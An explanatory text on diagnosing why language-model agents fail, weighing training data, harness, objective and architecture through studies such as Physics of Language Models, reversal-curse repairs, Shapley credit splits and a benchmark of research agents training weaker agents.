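*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how well language models imitate customers by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They tended to give all the information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly changed course instead of objecting. An agent trained with such customers gets little practice at asking for missing details or handling complaints.

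*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. If an agent's score falls by a few points after deployment, the original test may therefore have been too easy, in which case the agent's training doesn't need to change.

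Judging an algorithm on synthetic data can be misleading. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained two models to reply to Reddit posts as a person would, one on 10,000 replies written by a language model and the other on about 10,000 written by people. They trained both with GRPO, using the same amount of computation and a reward for producing a reply close in meaning to the one in the dataset. The reward climbed steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the real ones.

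To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of reply was to Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither set. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen's own. Human replies varied much more and were generally harder to predict. Some people agreed or disagreed with a post, while others mocked it or wrote about their feelings. Wu and Khatua conclude that training on synthetic replies mostly taught the model to stay within the range of what language models already write.

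A team would have credited the algorithm if it had seen only the synthetic results, and might have blamed the algorithm if it had seen only the real ones. But the flat curve doesn't prove that the algorithm can't learn from real people. The reward compares each attempt with a single stored reply, so a believable answer scores badly if the person who replied was joking. The two curves also measure progress on different sets of replies. A stronger test would score both trained models on the same unseen human replies, using a measure that accepts more than one good answer. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case, and suggest that a few real replies might seed more varied synthetic ones.

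## When the model's design is to blame

An agent may still reason badly after its developers have corrected the training labels and added the conditions missing from the sandbox. That alone is weak evidence that the model's design is at fault, because the data may have other gaps.

Comparing designs gives stronger evidence. Researchers train networks of different designs from scratch on the same data, with the same number of parameters and training tokens, and tune each design separately. The data has to contain enough examples of the skill for at least one design to learn it. If one network learns the skill and another doesn't, the design caused the difference. The gap is architectural if the weaker design would need an infeasible amount of resources to catch up.

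Papers often blame the architecture with less evidence than this. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although both could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Zhang attributes the mismatch to the architecture, not to scale, training data or prompting. But the training data could easily contribute. In software version numbers, 9.11 comes after 9.9, and GPT-4o's justification for its answer mentioned versions. Zhang examined existing transformers, so the evidence can't separate the effect of their design from the effect of the text they were trained on.

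In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions to puzzles in which a model must put a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Its accuracy on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this as support for an architectural ceiling, but acknowledge that separating a limit of capacity from a limit of data would require larger models and datasets. When they gave twelve models access to an exact search program, accuracy rose from 17–42 percent to 76–94 percent. That is a good reason to use the program, but it doesn't show why the models failed without it, because the program solves the puzzle itself.

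### What a network can express and what it learns

A model's design can hold it back in two ways. The network may be unable to *express* a computation, meaning that no setting of its weights would carry it out. Or suitable weights may exist, but training doesn't find them with a realistic amount of data, which is a problem of *learnability*. Theorists mostly study expressivity because they can prove results about it without training anything, but developers more often run into learnability problems.

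*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives an example of a network that can express a computation but fails to learn it. Suppose a network has learned to follow a chain of two facts, and we freeze it, add new layers on top, and train only the new layers to follow a chain of three. The enlarged network can express the longer computation, but in practice this training fails completely. The frozen layers kept only what they needed for two facts and discarded details that the third step requires.

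### The argument from computational complexity

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer a formal argument that agents must fail on some tasks. It is about expressivity, and it goes like this:

1. To process a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a transformer compares every token with every other. This takes about N²·d operations.
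2. The amount of work depends on the length of the prompt and not on how hard the question is. On any 17-token prompt, Llama-3.2-3B performs the same 109,243,372,873 operations.
3. Some tasks need more work than that. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, guarantees that there are problems a computer can solve in a given time but not in substantially less.
4. So if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, the model can't carry it out and will make up an answer.
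5. A second agent has the same limit, so in general it can't check the first agent's work either.

Their example of checking is a claimed shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing it with every alternative means examining about 10¹⁷ routes.

The argument is right that a model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation, and that no training data will change this. But the limit is much higher than the argument suggests. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only when n is larger than d, which is 4,096 in a typical model with 8 billion parameters. The formula also leaves out most of the computation on short prompts. For a 17-token prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, which uses 3,072 numbers per token, N²·d is less than 900,000, about 120,000 times smaller than the count Sikka and Sikka measured.

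One of the paper's examples, matrix multiplication, doesn't fit its theorem. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ steps. But a prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so the square of its length, N², is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The route example assumes brute force, but a standard exact method needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities.

Written reasoning weakens the argument further. A model performs new computation for every token it writes, and it can use what it wrote earlier. Zhang summarises a proof by Li and colleagues that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a restricted class of problems when it answers without intermediate steps. If it writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they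 describe, because each step still involves the same bounded amount of computation and the token budget is too small for many hard tasks. The budget does constrain the model, but developers can raise it, so it isn't a property of the network.

Tools and memory also change what the theorem applies to. An agent that can run code only has to write a short program for the route problem, and an ordinary computer then does the 400 million steps. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can achieve more than a single model, and they mention composite systems as a way around the limit.

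A worst-case theorem may be correct and still have nothing to do with the failure a developer is looking at. The refund agent that opened the wrong Maria Lopez's record had to compare two email addresses, which takes a few dozen steps. Other theorems are too general to show that any particular design is at fault. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and inputs and define a "correct" answer that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's on the second input, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. As they note, the proof covers every architecture and training method, so it gives no reason to replace a transformer with something else.

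### Whether an agent can compute anything

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single transformer with an agent built from transformers. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with an unlimited tape for memory, and a system is *Turing complete* if it can compute anything such a machine can. Many earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete build a different network for each maximum input length. Qiao and colleagues instead consider one fixed network given inputs of any length.

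They prove that a fixed transformer with finite numerical precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with written reasoning. Rounding eventually makes its position signals repeat and pushes some attention weights to zero. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. If someone changes one token before the last in a text of n tokens, the output of a network with L layers changes by at most

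C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the network. This shrinks towards zero as the text grows, but changing one digit in a sum still changes the answer. On long enough expressions, the model therefore can't prefer the right answer by any fixed margin. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't tell a developer at what length the trouble starts.

An agent avoids this limit. In Qiao and colleagues' construction, one transformer decides whether to continue, another carries out one step of a Turing machine, and simple tools read and update an external memory. Repeating this loop reproduces the machine's whole computation, so the agent is Turing complete.

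The proof depends on assumptions that deployed agents don't meet. Qiao and colleagues construct the weights directly, so the result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The memory has to grow with the length of the computation, and neither the tools nor the transformers can ever make a mistake. The theorem removes a theoretical objection to agents, but it doesn't show that a real one will work.

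Their experiment shows how much the last assumption matters. They had language models solve 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators, either in one response or one operation at a time with an external memory. At 30 operators, the step-by-step agents scored 18 to 35 points higher. On short expressions they sometimes did no better or worse, because each extra call is another chance for error. Working step by step raised GLM4.5-air's accuracy over all the expressions from 72.9 to 83.4 percent. The agent still chose the wrong operation 60 times and miscalculated 66 times, and another 90 runs failed because of cut-off or badly formatted output. As with the lookahead routines that helped greedy agents, the gain came from the harness, with no change to the model's weights.

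### A lookup task with unlimited clean data

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* comes close to the ideal comparison of designs. In its main test of reasoning depth, the prompt lists links between items, and the model must name the item k links after a given one. If Ann leads to Bo, Bo to Cy and Cy to Di, the item three links after Ann is Di. The model must answer without writing down the items in between. One version has up to 375 items and chains of up to 8 links. Another uses longer item names, with up to 125 items and chains of up to 16 links.

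A program generates the examples, so the model never runs out of new ones and can't have memorised the test. Every answer is correct. The training set includes chains of every length up to the maximum, because networks learn to follow one link, then two, then three, and skipping the intermediate lengths makes success depend heavily on luck. Allen-Zhu trains all designs on the same examples in the same order for the same number of steps, and reports each design's best accuracy over several learning rates. If one design still does better, missing examples or wrong labels can't be the reason.

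The design change he tested is small. In a standard transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, which searches the whole preceding text even when a token needs something from its immediate neighbour. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model has to recall B. The first A can't look ahead to B, so one attention layer has to copy A's information into B's position before another layer can find it. A *Canon layer* supplies this local copying directly. It replaces the numbers hₜ that represent token t with

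h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where the w's are learned weights and ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. Each token thus receives a weighted mix of itself and the three tokens before it.

Canon layers added about 0.5 percent more parameters and made reasoning two to four times deeper. On the version of the task with up to 8 links, a standard transformer's accuracy was near zero at 4 links, while the same network with Canon layers answered more than half the 8-link questions correctly. On the version with up to 16 links, the standard transformer failed completely, while the network with Canon layers reached high accuracy even at 16.

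The extra copying alone can't explain such a large gain, since it saves at most one attention layer. In some runs, the two networks learned one-link questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains. Putting Canon layers in just the first block recovered little of the benefit. Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers speed up learning by giving training a direct route for correcting what the network stores at earlier tokens. He stresses that the gain is in efficiency, since the standard transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training steps. Whether the standard transformer's gap counts as architectural depends on how much extra training a developer can do.

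Allen-Zhu nevertheless believes that failures in complex reasoning typically come from the training data, which often has too few examples of intermediate or high difficulty. His results are consistent with this. He deliberately removed the data problems, so his experiment shows what the design contributes when the data is good, but not how often the design is the main obstacle for a model trained on ordinary text.

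### The same designs on ordinary text

Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* extends the comparison to real text. The paper is dated December 2025, when its code and results were already public, but Allen-Zhu finished writing it later. It reports 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. One run at the largest size cost about $100,000.

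Sixteen of the runs compared transformers with and without Canon layers. In an earlier test with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs had mostly hidden the benefit. In the new runs, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best standard model on the average of 13 benchmarks, in all four combinations of model size and training length. The gains were modest, at 0.8 to 1.5 points. The largest model with Canon layers also reached the standard model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30 percent fewer training tokens. The earlier test wasn't sensitive enough to show the difference, so its result wasn't evidence that the designs were equally good.

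The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison tests the two changes together. The tuning was careful, however, which matters a lot in such comparisons. Allen-Zhu cites a study by Wen and colleagues of new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Their inventors had claimed savings of 29 to 50 percent, but against a well-tuned baseline the optimizers saved at most 9 percent in a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

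Changing the training text made more difference than changing the model's design. Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each of three collections, and their average scores on ten benchmarks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. Adding Canon layers raised scores on the same benchmarks by about one point.

The other 48 runs compared three kinds of *linear model*. These compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token. Nearly all the linear models matched or beat the ordinary transformer on the standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one of the years. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models with 8 billion parameters.

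| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1 | At least 99.1 |
| 500 tokens | At least 99.5 | 94.9–98.2 |
| 2,000 tokens | More than 97 | At most 68.2 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6 with Canon layers | At most 50.2 |

This is the clearest case of a gap that depends on the model's design. Both kinds of model learned from the same text, and the other differences in training mostly favoured the linear models. These models also had far more memory than they needed to store five names and years. But Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training or a better mix of data would close the gap, so this result, too, shows that one design learns the skill much more slowly.

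Even in a well-matched comparison, readers can credit the wrong part of a design. Gated DeltaNet, an elaborate linear model, beat a simpler one at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the standard average. Once both had Canon layers, which pass information between neighbouring tokens, their scores were within 0.3 points. Much of Gated DeltaNet's advantage seems to have come from a better way of passing that information rather than from its elaborate memory.

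### The two-step question

Allen-Zhu also tested what may be the simplest two-step question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then lists three other people, each matched with someone from the first group born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of someone from the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

Almost every model scored close to that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 percent, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Canon layers didn't solve the problem, and the hybrids of attention and linear layers that Allen-Zhu tried separately didn't either.

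When every design fails on the same data, the comparison gives no reason to prefer one of them, and the data becomes a more likely cause. The synthetic experiments support this, because a standard transformer about 80 times smaller than the largest of these models learned to follow four links when its training data contained plenty of examples. That small network learned nothing else, so the result doesn't show how many such examples a general model would need among its web text.

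Allen-Zhu therefore recommends both using Canon layers and adding reasoning examples early in pretraining. Canon layers help a network learn from the examples it gets, but they can't supply examples that the text lacks. In his earlier work, a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions could learn to correct errors through fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. If that holds more widely, another possible explanation for the result of Guo and colleagues' puzzle experiment is that its 5,000 examples came too late. The advice about early reasoning data is still untested at this scale, because all 64 runs used the same text.

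Current agents may still be able to answer two-step questions, despite these scores. Allen-Zhu deliberately tested base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or reason, because later training would have made it harder to see what the design contributed. The models had at most ten tokens for their answer, so they couldn't work through the problem in writing. A deployed agent can first write down who shares the person's birth year and then look up that year. This turns the question into two single lookups, and the transformers got at least 99 percent of those right when there was no unrelated text.

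Unwritten reasoning may still matter for agents. Allen-Zhu points out that a model able to take four internal steps for each of eight written steps can cover 32 steps in total. A developer would have to test a particular agent with its usual written reasoning and tools to find out whether its unwritten reasoning limits it.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to use a single fact because it learned the fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". For example, a model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" and still be unable to name her when asked who directed it. The researchers used fictitious celebrities so that the models couldn't already know the answers. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and they paired them at random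 (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

This counts as a failure only if the reversed statement follows from the original. For example, "a dog is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the problem using matching relations, such as "directed" and "was directed by".

The curse affects facts stored in a model's weights. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that models use facts in their prompt much more flexibly. A refund agent that reads Maria's record should be able to find her customer number from her name, or her name from the number. If it had learned the numbers through fine-tuning, it might be able to do only one of these.

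The reversal curse seems to be the fault of the training objective or the network. In next-token prediction, a model that reads "A is B" is trained to predict B from A, but never A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to this objective. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on forward facts leaves the weights that would store the reversed facts at zero.

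Yet changing the training text can also fix this failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the network and next-token prediction but added a copy of each training passage with its words in reverse order, leaving multi-word names intact. On artificial pairs of names, accuracy on unseen reversals rose from 0 to 100 percent. When they also reversed the words within names, accuracy was 95.8 percent with two-word names but only 2 percent with five-word names.

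Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two other repairs. In the first, they blanked out words and trained a network that can look in both directions to fill them in. In the second, they kept a left-to-right network but put a copy of the sentence with blanks before the full sentence, so the model had to use that copy to predict the missing words. Models given standard next-token training scored near zero on all the datasets in the last column.

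| Repair | Network | Accuracy on reversed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Add reversed text | Left to right | 100% on artificial name pairs |
| Place a copy with blanks before each sentence | Left to right | 99.5% on simple symbols, 16.7% on nonsense words, 45.0% on invented celebrities |
| Fill in blanks | Looks both ways | 100%, 60.2% and 86.4% on the same three datasets |

The last two rows don't show which network is better, because the models also differed in size and pretraining. For the nonsense words and celebrities, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a BERT model with 340 million parameters to a Gemma model with 4 billion.

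A team that tried only one of these repairs might diagnose missing data, the wrong objective or the wrong network, depending on which repair it chose, and the repair's success would support that diagnosis. The repairs all work because they make the model predict A from B at some point in training. When Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this on their own two repairs by never blanking out A, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets.

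The labels "data" and "objective" also overlap here. Training on reversed text is much the same as training the model to predict the previous word, which one could call a new objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe placing a copy of each sentence, with blanks, before the original as a new objective, but it changes the text, and the model still predicts the next token.

Still, a shortage of examples showing that facts can be reversed doesn't fully explain the failure. Golovneva and colleagues' standard model had seen half of the artificial pairs in both directions but got none of the others right. More such examples may not teach the general rule, and training may have to cover each fact in reverse. Reversed text also helped less with real facts. When models with 1.4 billion parameters had ten attempts to name a celebrity from a parent's name, reversed text raised accuracy only from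 3.9 to 10.4 percent for the same amount of computation.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined how the repaired models represent a fact and its reverse. The two representations were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The models seem to have stored two separate entries instead of learning that both statements express the same fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the entries may be linked in a more complicated way.

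## Choosing between better algorithms and better data

Once a team knows which repairs make failed runs succeed, it has to choose which to adopt. Correcting a database entry takes minutes, while testing a new network can require pretraining runs that cost about $100,000 each. The table gives the usual remedy for each diagnosis and a result that would show that remedy was wrong.

| What the tests found | Remedy | Sign that the choice was wrong |
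|---|---|---|
| The task or grader is faulty | Repair the evaluation and regrade the saved runs | People who inspect the newly passed runs find that the agent hadn't done the work |
| The agent succeeds once someone corrects its inputs | Clean the source or repair the tool | The source is now correct, but the agent fails as often as before |
| The agent succeeds with a different prompt, plan or routine and the same weights | Change the harness | Error messages become rarer, but the agent solves no more tasks |
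| A copy trained on corrected or broader data succeeds | Curate or broaden the training data | An equal number of randomly chosen examples works just as well |
| Better data doesn't close the gap, but another design or objective does on the same data | Change the objective or the network | The old version catches up after careful tuning or a better choice of examples |

The last mistake is easy to make, because a model that isn't learning can look incapable of learning. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained two models with the same algorithm on the same 30,000 problems. Qwen3-4B improved steadily, but Qwen2.5-7B's average reward stayed near zero. They then had Qwen2.5-7B try each problem eight times, dropped the problems it always or never solved, and matched the remaining mix of difficulty to what Qwen3-4B had faced. Qwen2.5-7B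 then started to improve with the same algorithm, because the original problems had been too hard for it.

### An invented example with 200 failures

In this invented example, a company has 200 recorded failures from its refund agent. An audit finds that 30 are grader or task errors, which leaves 170 genuine failures. The team reruns each of these under four conditions: unchanged as a control, with clean inputs, with a correct plan supplied, and with both clean inputs and a correct plan.

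Clean inputs alone fix 60 failures, and a supplied plan alone fixes 50. Both figures include the same 20 failures, which either repair would fix. Applying both repairs together fixes 125.

Used separately, the two repairs fix 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different failures, since either one fixes the 20 they share. Together they fix 125, so the other 125 − 90 = 35 must need both. Adding 60 and 50 gives 110, which counts the 20 shared failures twice and leaves out the 35. The simplest fair rule splits the credit for the 20 and the 35 equally between the two repairs.

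| Failures repaired by | Number | Credit to inputs | Credit to planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs but not a plan | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A plan but not clean inputs | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Either one | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the two together | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Nothing the team tried | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 170 | 67.5 | 57.5 |

The same credit comes from averaging what each repair adds when the team applies it first and when it applies it second:

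inputs = ½ [60 + (125 − 50)] = 67.5

planning = ½ [50 + (125 − 60)] = 57.5

These are Shapley values, which Shah used to divide responsibility among the steps of a run. Economists and forecasters use them on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses them to split progress in image recognition among algorithms, computing power and data, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 809 language models.

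Averaged credit is a poor guide to choosing a repair. A team that can make only one should compare how many failures each would fix alone, 60 versus 50. If the team has already cleaned its inputs, a plan would fix another 65 failures, more than either repair would alone.

The table assumes that the 125 failures fixed by the combined repairs include all 90 that at least one repair fixes alone. This can be false, because one repair can interfere with the other. For example, a plan written for the old inputs might tell the agent to look for a field that the cleaning removed. If the combination failed to fix 10 of the 90, then 45 failures would need both repairs, and only 35 would not be fixed by either repair or the combination. The totals of 60, 50 and 125 would stay the same, so the team has to check individual failures to notice.

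The repair counts are also upper limits on what real remedies can achieve. The supplied plans are always right because someone who knows the answer wrote them. A lookahead routine such as FLARE, or a model fine-tuned on planning examples, will sometimes plan badly, and cleaning a live database will miss some bad records. Suppose the cleaning fixes 70 percent of the bad inputs and the new planner produces a usable plan 60 percent of the time, independently of the inputs. Cleaning alone then repairs 42 failures, the planner alone repairs 30, and the two together repair about 78 instead of 125. Failures that need both remedies have the lowest repair rate, 42 percent, because both must work.

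This limit applies only to gains from supplying inputs or plans. Fine-tuning on planning examples might also make the agent better at carrying out plans, and the experiment with supplied plans wouldn't measure that improvement. The limit is too high if a supplied plan reveals the answer.

### Running a small pilot

A pilot measures how much the real remedies improve the agent. The team needs four versions of the agent, one for each combination of old or new data with the old or new algorithm. As in the earlier training comparisons, all four should start from the same model, get equal computation and be tuned separately. The scores and costs below are also invented.

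| Version | Success on held-out tasks | Extra cost | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current data and algorithm | 40% | – | – |
| New data | 46% | $6,000 | 1.0 point |
| New algorithm | 44% | $2,000 | 2.0 points |
| Both | 53% | $8,000 | 1.6 points |

The *interaction* is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, here 13 − 6 − 4 = 3 points. The new algorithm gives the most per dollar, but the new data may still be worth adding afterward. With the algorithm in place, the data adds nine points for $6,000, or 1.5 points per $1,000, compared with 1 point per $1,000 on its own.

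The held-out tasks should be new, because the team chose its remedies to fix the old failures. They should also include the kinds of tasks the agent already handles, to test whether a remedy breaks runs that used to succeed. The 200-failure experiment couldn't test this because it reran only failures.

A team should compare the costs of the two fixes as carefully as their scores. Correcting a dataset is mostly a one-off expense, whereas a lookahead routine uses extra tokens on every run, so the team has to add up both over the same period, including failed attempts. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which trained agents to manage simulated businesses, lists 62 training runs and 32 evaluations across the whole project. Its main reinforcement learning run cost $605.82 in computing, but the larger campaign cost about $6,500. The study compared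 four versions of the agent from the same 24 saved states and kept one business aside for testing. When a model broke down before finishing, the study gave it a preset failure score instead of dropping the run.

### Experiments that varied both

Published experiments of this kind are rare. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports one on an agent that uses tools. In its example, an agent guesses two airport codes, gets an error that no route is available, and tells the user there are no flights. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives this run a reward of zero, the same as any other failure.

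The study changed training in two ways. It added hints to what the agent reads, chosen according to the agent's recent mistakes. It also changed the algorithm to give more weight to runs whose errors are easy to identify and repair. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 tasks and tested it without hints on 400 others.

| Training | Hints stay fixed | Hints adapt to mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All runs weighted equally | 34.75% | 34.50% |
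| Runs weighted by type of error | 35.50% | 40.25% |

Together the two changes added 5.5 points, though a team that tried either one alone would probably have dropped it. A plausible reason is that GRPO can't learn from a problem the model always fails. Hints turn some of those failures into successes, so the weighting can affect what the model learns from those problems. The extra training time was modest, about 7 percent per step in a separate comparison.

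But Hu and colleagues trained each version only once. With 400 test tasks, the interaction of 5.0 points has a standard error of about 4.8 points if the four scores are independent. Testing every version on the same tasks reduces that error, while chance differences between training runs increase it. The result is a good reason to include the combined version in a pilot, but it isn't strong evidence that the two changes depend on each other.

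Other studies changed both the data and the algorithm without testing every combination. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged 29.8 percent on AIME 2025 problems after fine-tuning on complete recorded runs, compared with 3.7 percent after fine-tuning on solutions with tool calls pasted in. When they trained the better model further with reinforcement learning, a basic algorithm raised its score to 40.9 percent and an improved one raised it to 68.1 percent. The better data therefore added about 26 points, and the better algorithm added about 27. They didn't report running the improved algorithm on the model trained on pasted solutions, so we don't know whether it could have made up for the poor data.

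Zhu and Kang's comparison leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't show how much the newer algorithms would add once the labels were clean.

A team also needs to specify what it means by "more data" before it can estimate the cost. Lyu and colleagues found that training on 15,000 synthetic tool-use tasks clearly beat training on 5,000, and that reinforcement learning gained much more than supervised fine-tuning from the same amount of data. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), however, going from 1,000 to 20,000 maths problems did not raise the best score, while choosing harder problems did. A team that only doubles its dataset in a pilot could therefore conclude that data won't help when it just needed different examples.

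### A grid of old and new pretraining recipes

The largest crossed experiment concerns pretraining. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a 2025 blog post, proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with a fixed amount of computation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such a test, which paired seven model recipes with seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

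The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Their other figures suggest more overlap. Independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44, but they report that changing both improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If that is right, someone who already had the 2025 data gained little from the 2025 recipe at this scale.

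The very small scale probably favours data, however. The researchers point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design also matter mainly because they keep large training runs from breaking down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that, at a scale of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 that didn't depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may come from data quality, but notes that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates almost tenfold.

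A team can partly guard against this by running its pilot at two model sizes. If the better algorithm helps more at the larger size and the better data helps less, the smaller pilot's results are a bad guide to the full system.

### Letting research agents choose the remedy

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI agents can make these choices themselves. Six research agents were each given the job of improving a weaker agent. They all started with the same 9-billion-parameter base model, open datasets, training code and harness, and each had eight GPUs for 16 or 24 hours per task. The research agents could change the data and the training in all five tasks, and the harness in two. They could request scores and full trajectories on validation tasks, but could not see the final test tasks.

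The table shows the scores before any changes, the scores of the two best research agents, and the scores of a version of the model that human developers trained.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ³-bench | Toolathlon | AIME 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 32.9 | 8.9 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 46.7 | 22.7 |
| Improved by Kimi-K3 | 51.7 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 10.2 | 55.0 | 38.3 |
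| Improved by GPT-6-Astra | 53.7 | 13.5 | 49.7 | 7.9 | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Human-trained version | 55.4 | 20.2 | 64.1 | 21.6 | 75.0 | 47.3 |

GPT-6-Astra's work on SWE-bench Verified shows why the order of repairs matters. It first trained a model on successful solutions to 1,536 software issues, and the model solved 45 of 150 validation tasks. GPT-6-Astra then found from the trajectories that the harness was running the wrong copy of Python. Fixing that, with the weights unchanged, raised the total to 55. After GPT-6-Astra expanded the training set to 4,096 issues, the model solved 54 tasks after one pass through the data and 68 after a second. The extra data would have looked useless if training had stopped after the first pass. It may still not have helped, because GPT-6-Astra didn't run a second pass through the original 1,536 issues for comparison.

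Kimi-K3's results on Terminal-Bench favor combining remedies, but better data or luck may explain much of the advantage. The score stayed at 8.9 percent when Kimi-K3 could edit only the harness, reached 13.5 percent when it could change only data and training, and reached 22.4 percent when it had access to everything. The 8.9-point gap between the last two results may not come from adding harness changes to training, because these were separate research runs and Kimi-K3 could choose different data in each. During the unrestricted run, it tested a harness change with the weights fixed, and the agent solved 10 of 50 validation tasks both before and after.

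On SWE-bench Verified, a run limited to harness changes raised the score by five points, but Kimi-K3 never changed the harness in its unrestricted run. Research agents, too, can evidently overlook a useful fix.

Several of the recorded decisions show how a remedy can mislead:

- GPT-5.6-Sol meant to continue training an existing model but gave the wrong file path, so training began from random weights and the agent solved 0 of 50 tasks. Correcting the path, with the same data and learning rate, gave 12. The zero could easily have passed for bad data.
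- GPT-6-Astra repaired its harness's handling of malformed output. Turns with parsing errors fell from 35 to 23, but solved tasks fell from 13 to 9.
- GLM-5.2 almost doubled its terminal training data from 6,315 to 12,000 examples and still solved 8 of 50 tasks. With 15,000 examples it solved 5.
- Qwen-3.8-Max kept the number of examples fixed but included more in which the agent checks its work. Solved tasks rose from 5 to 9.

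An unchanged total can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. With instructions from GLM-5.2 to make small edits and run existing tests, its coding agent solved 52 of 150 tasks, the same number as before. Only 37 were tasks it had solved before, so it solved 15 new ones and failed 15 it had previously solved. Some of this change is probably chance, since the agent tried each task only once. But this kind of result violates the assumption in the 200-failure example, and a team looking only at totals would miss it.

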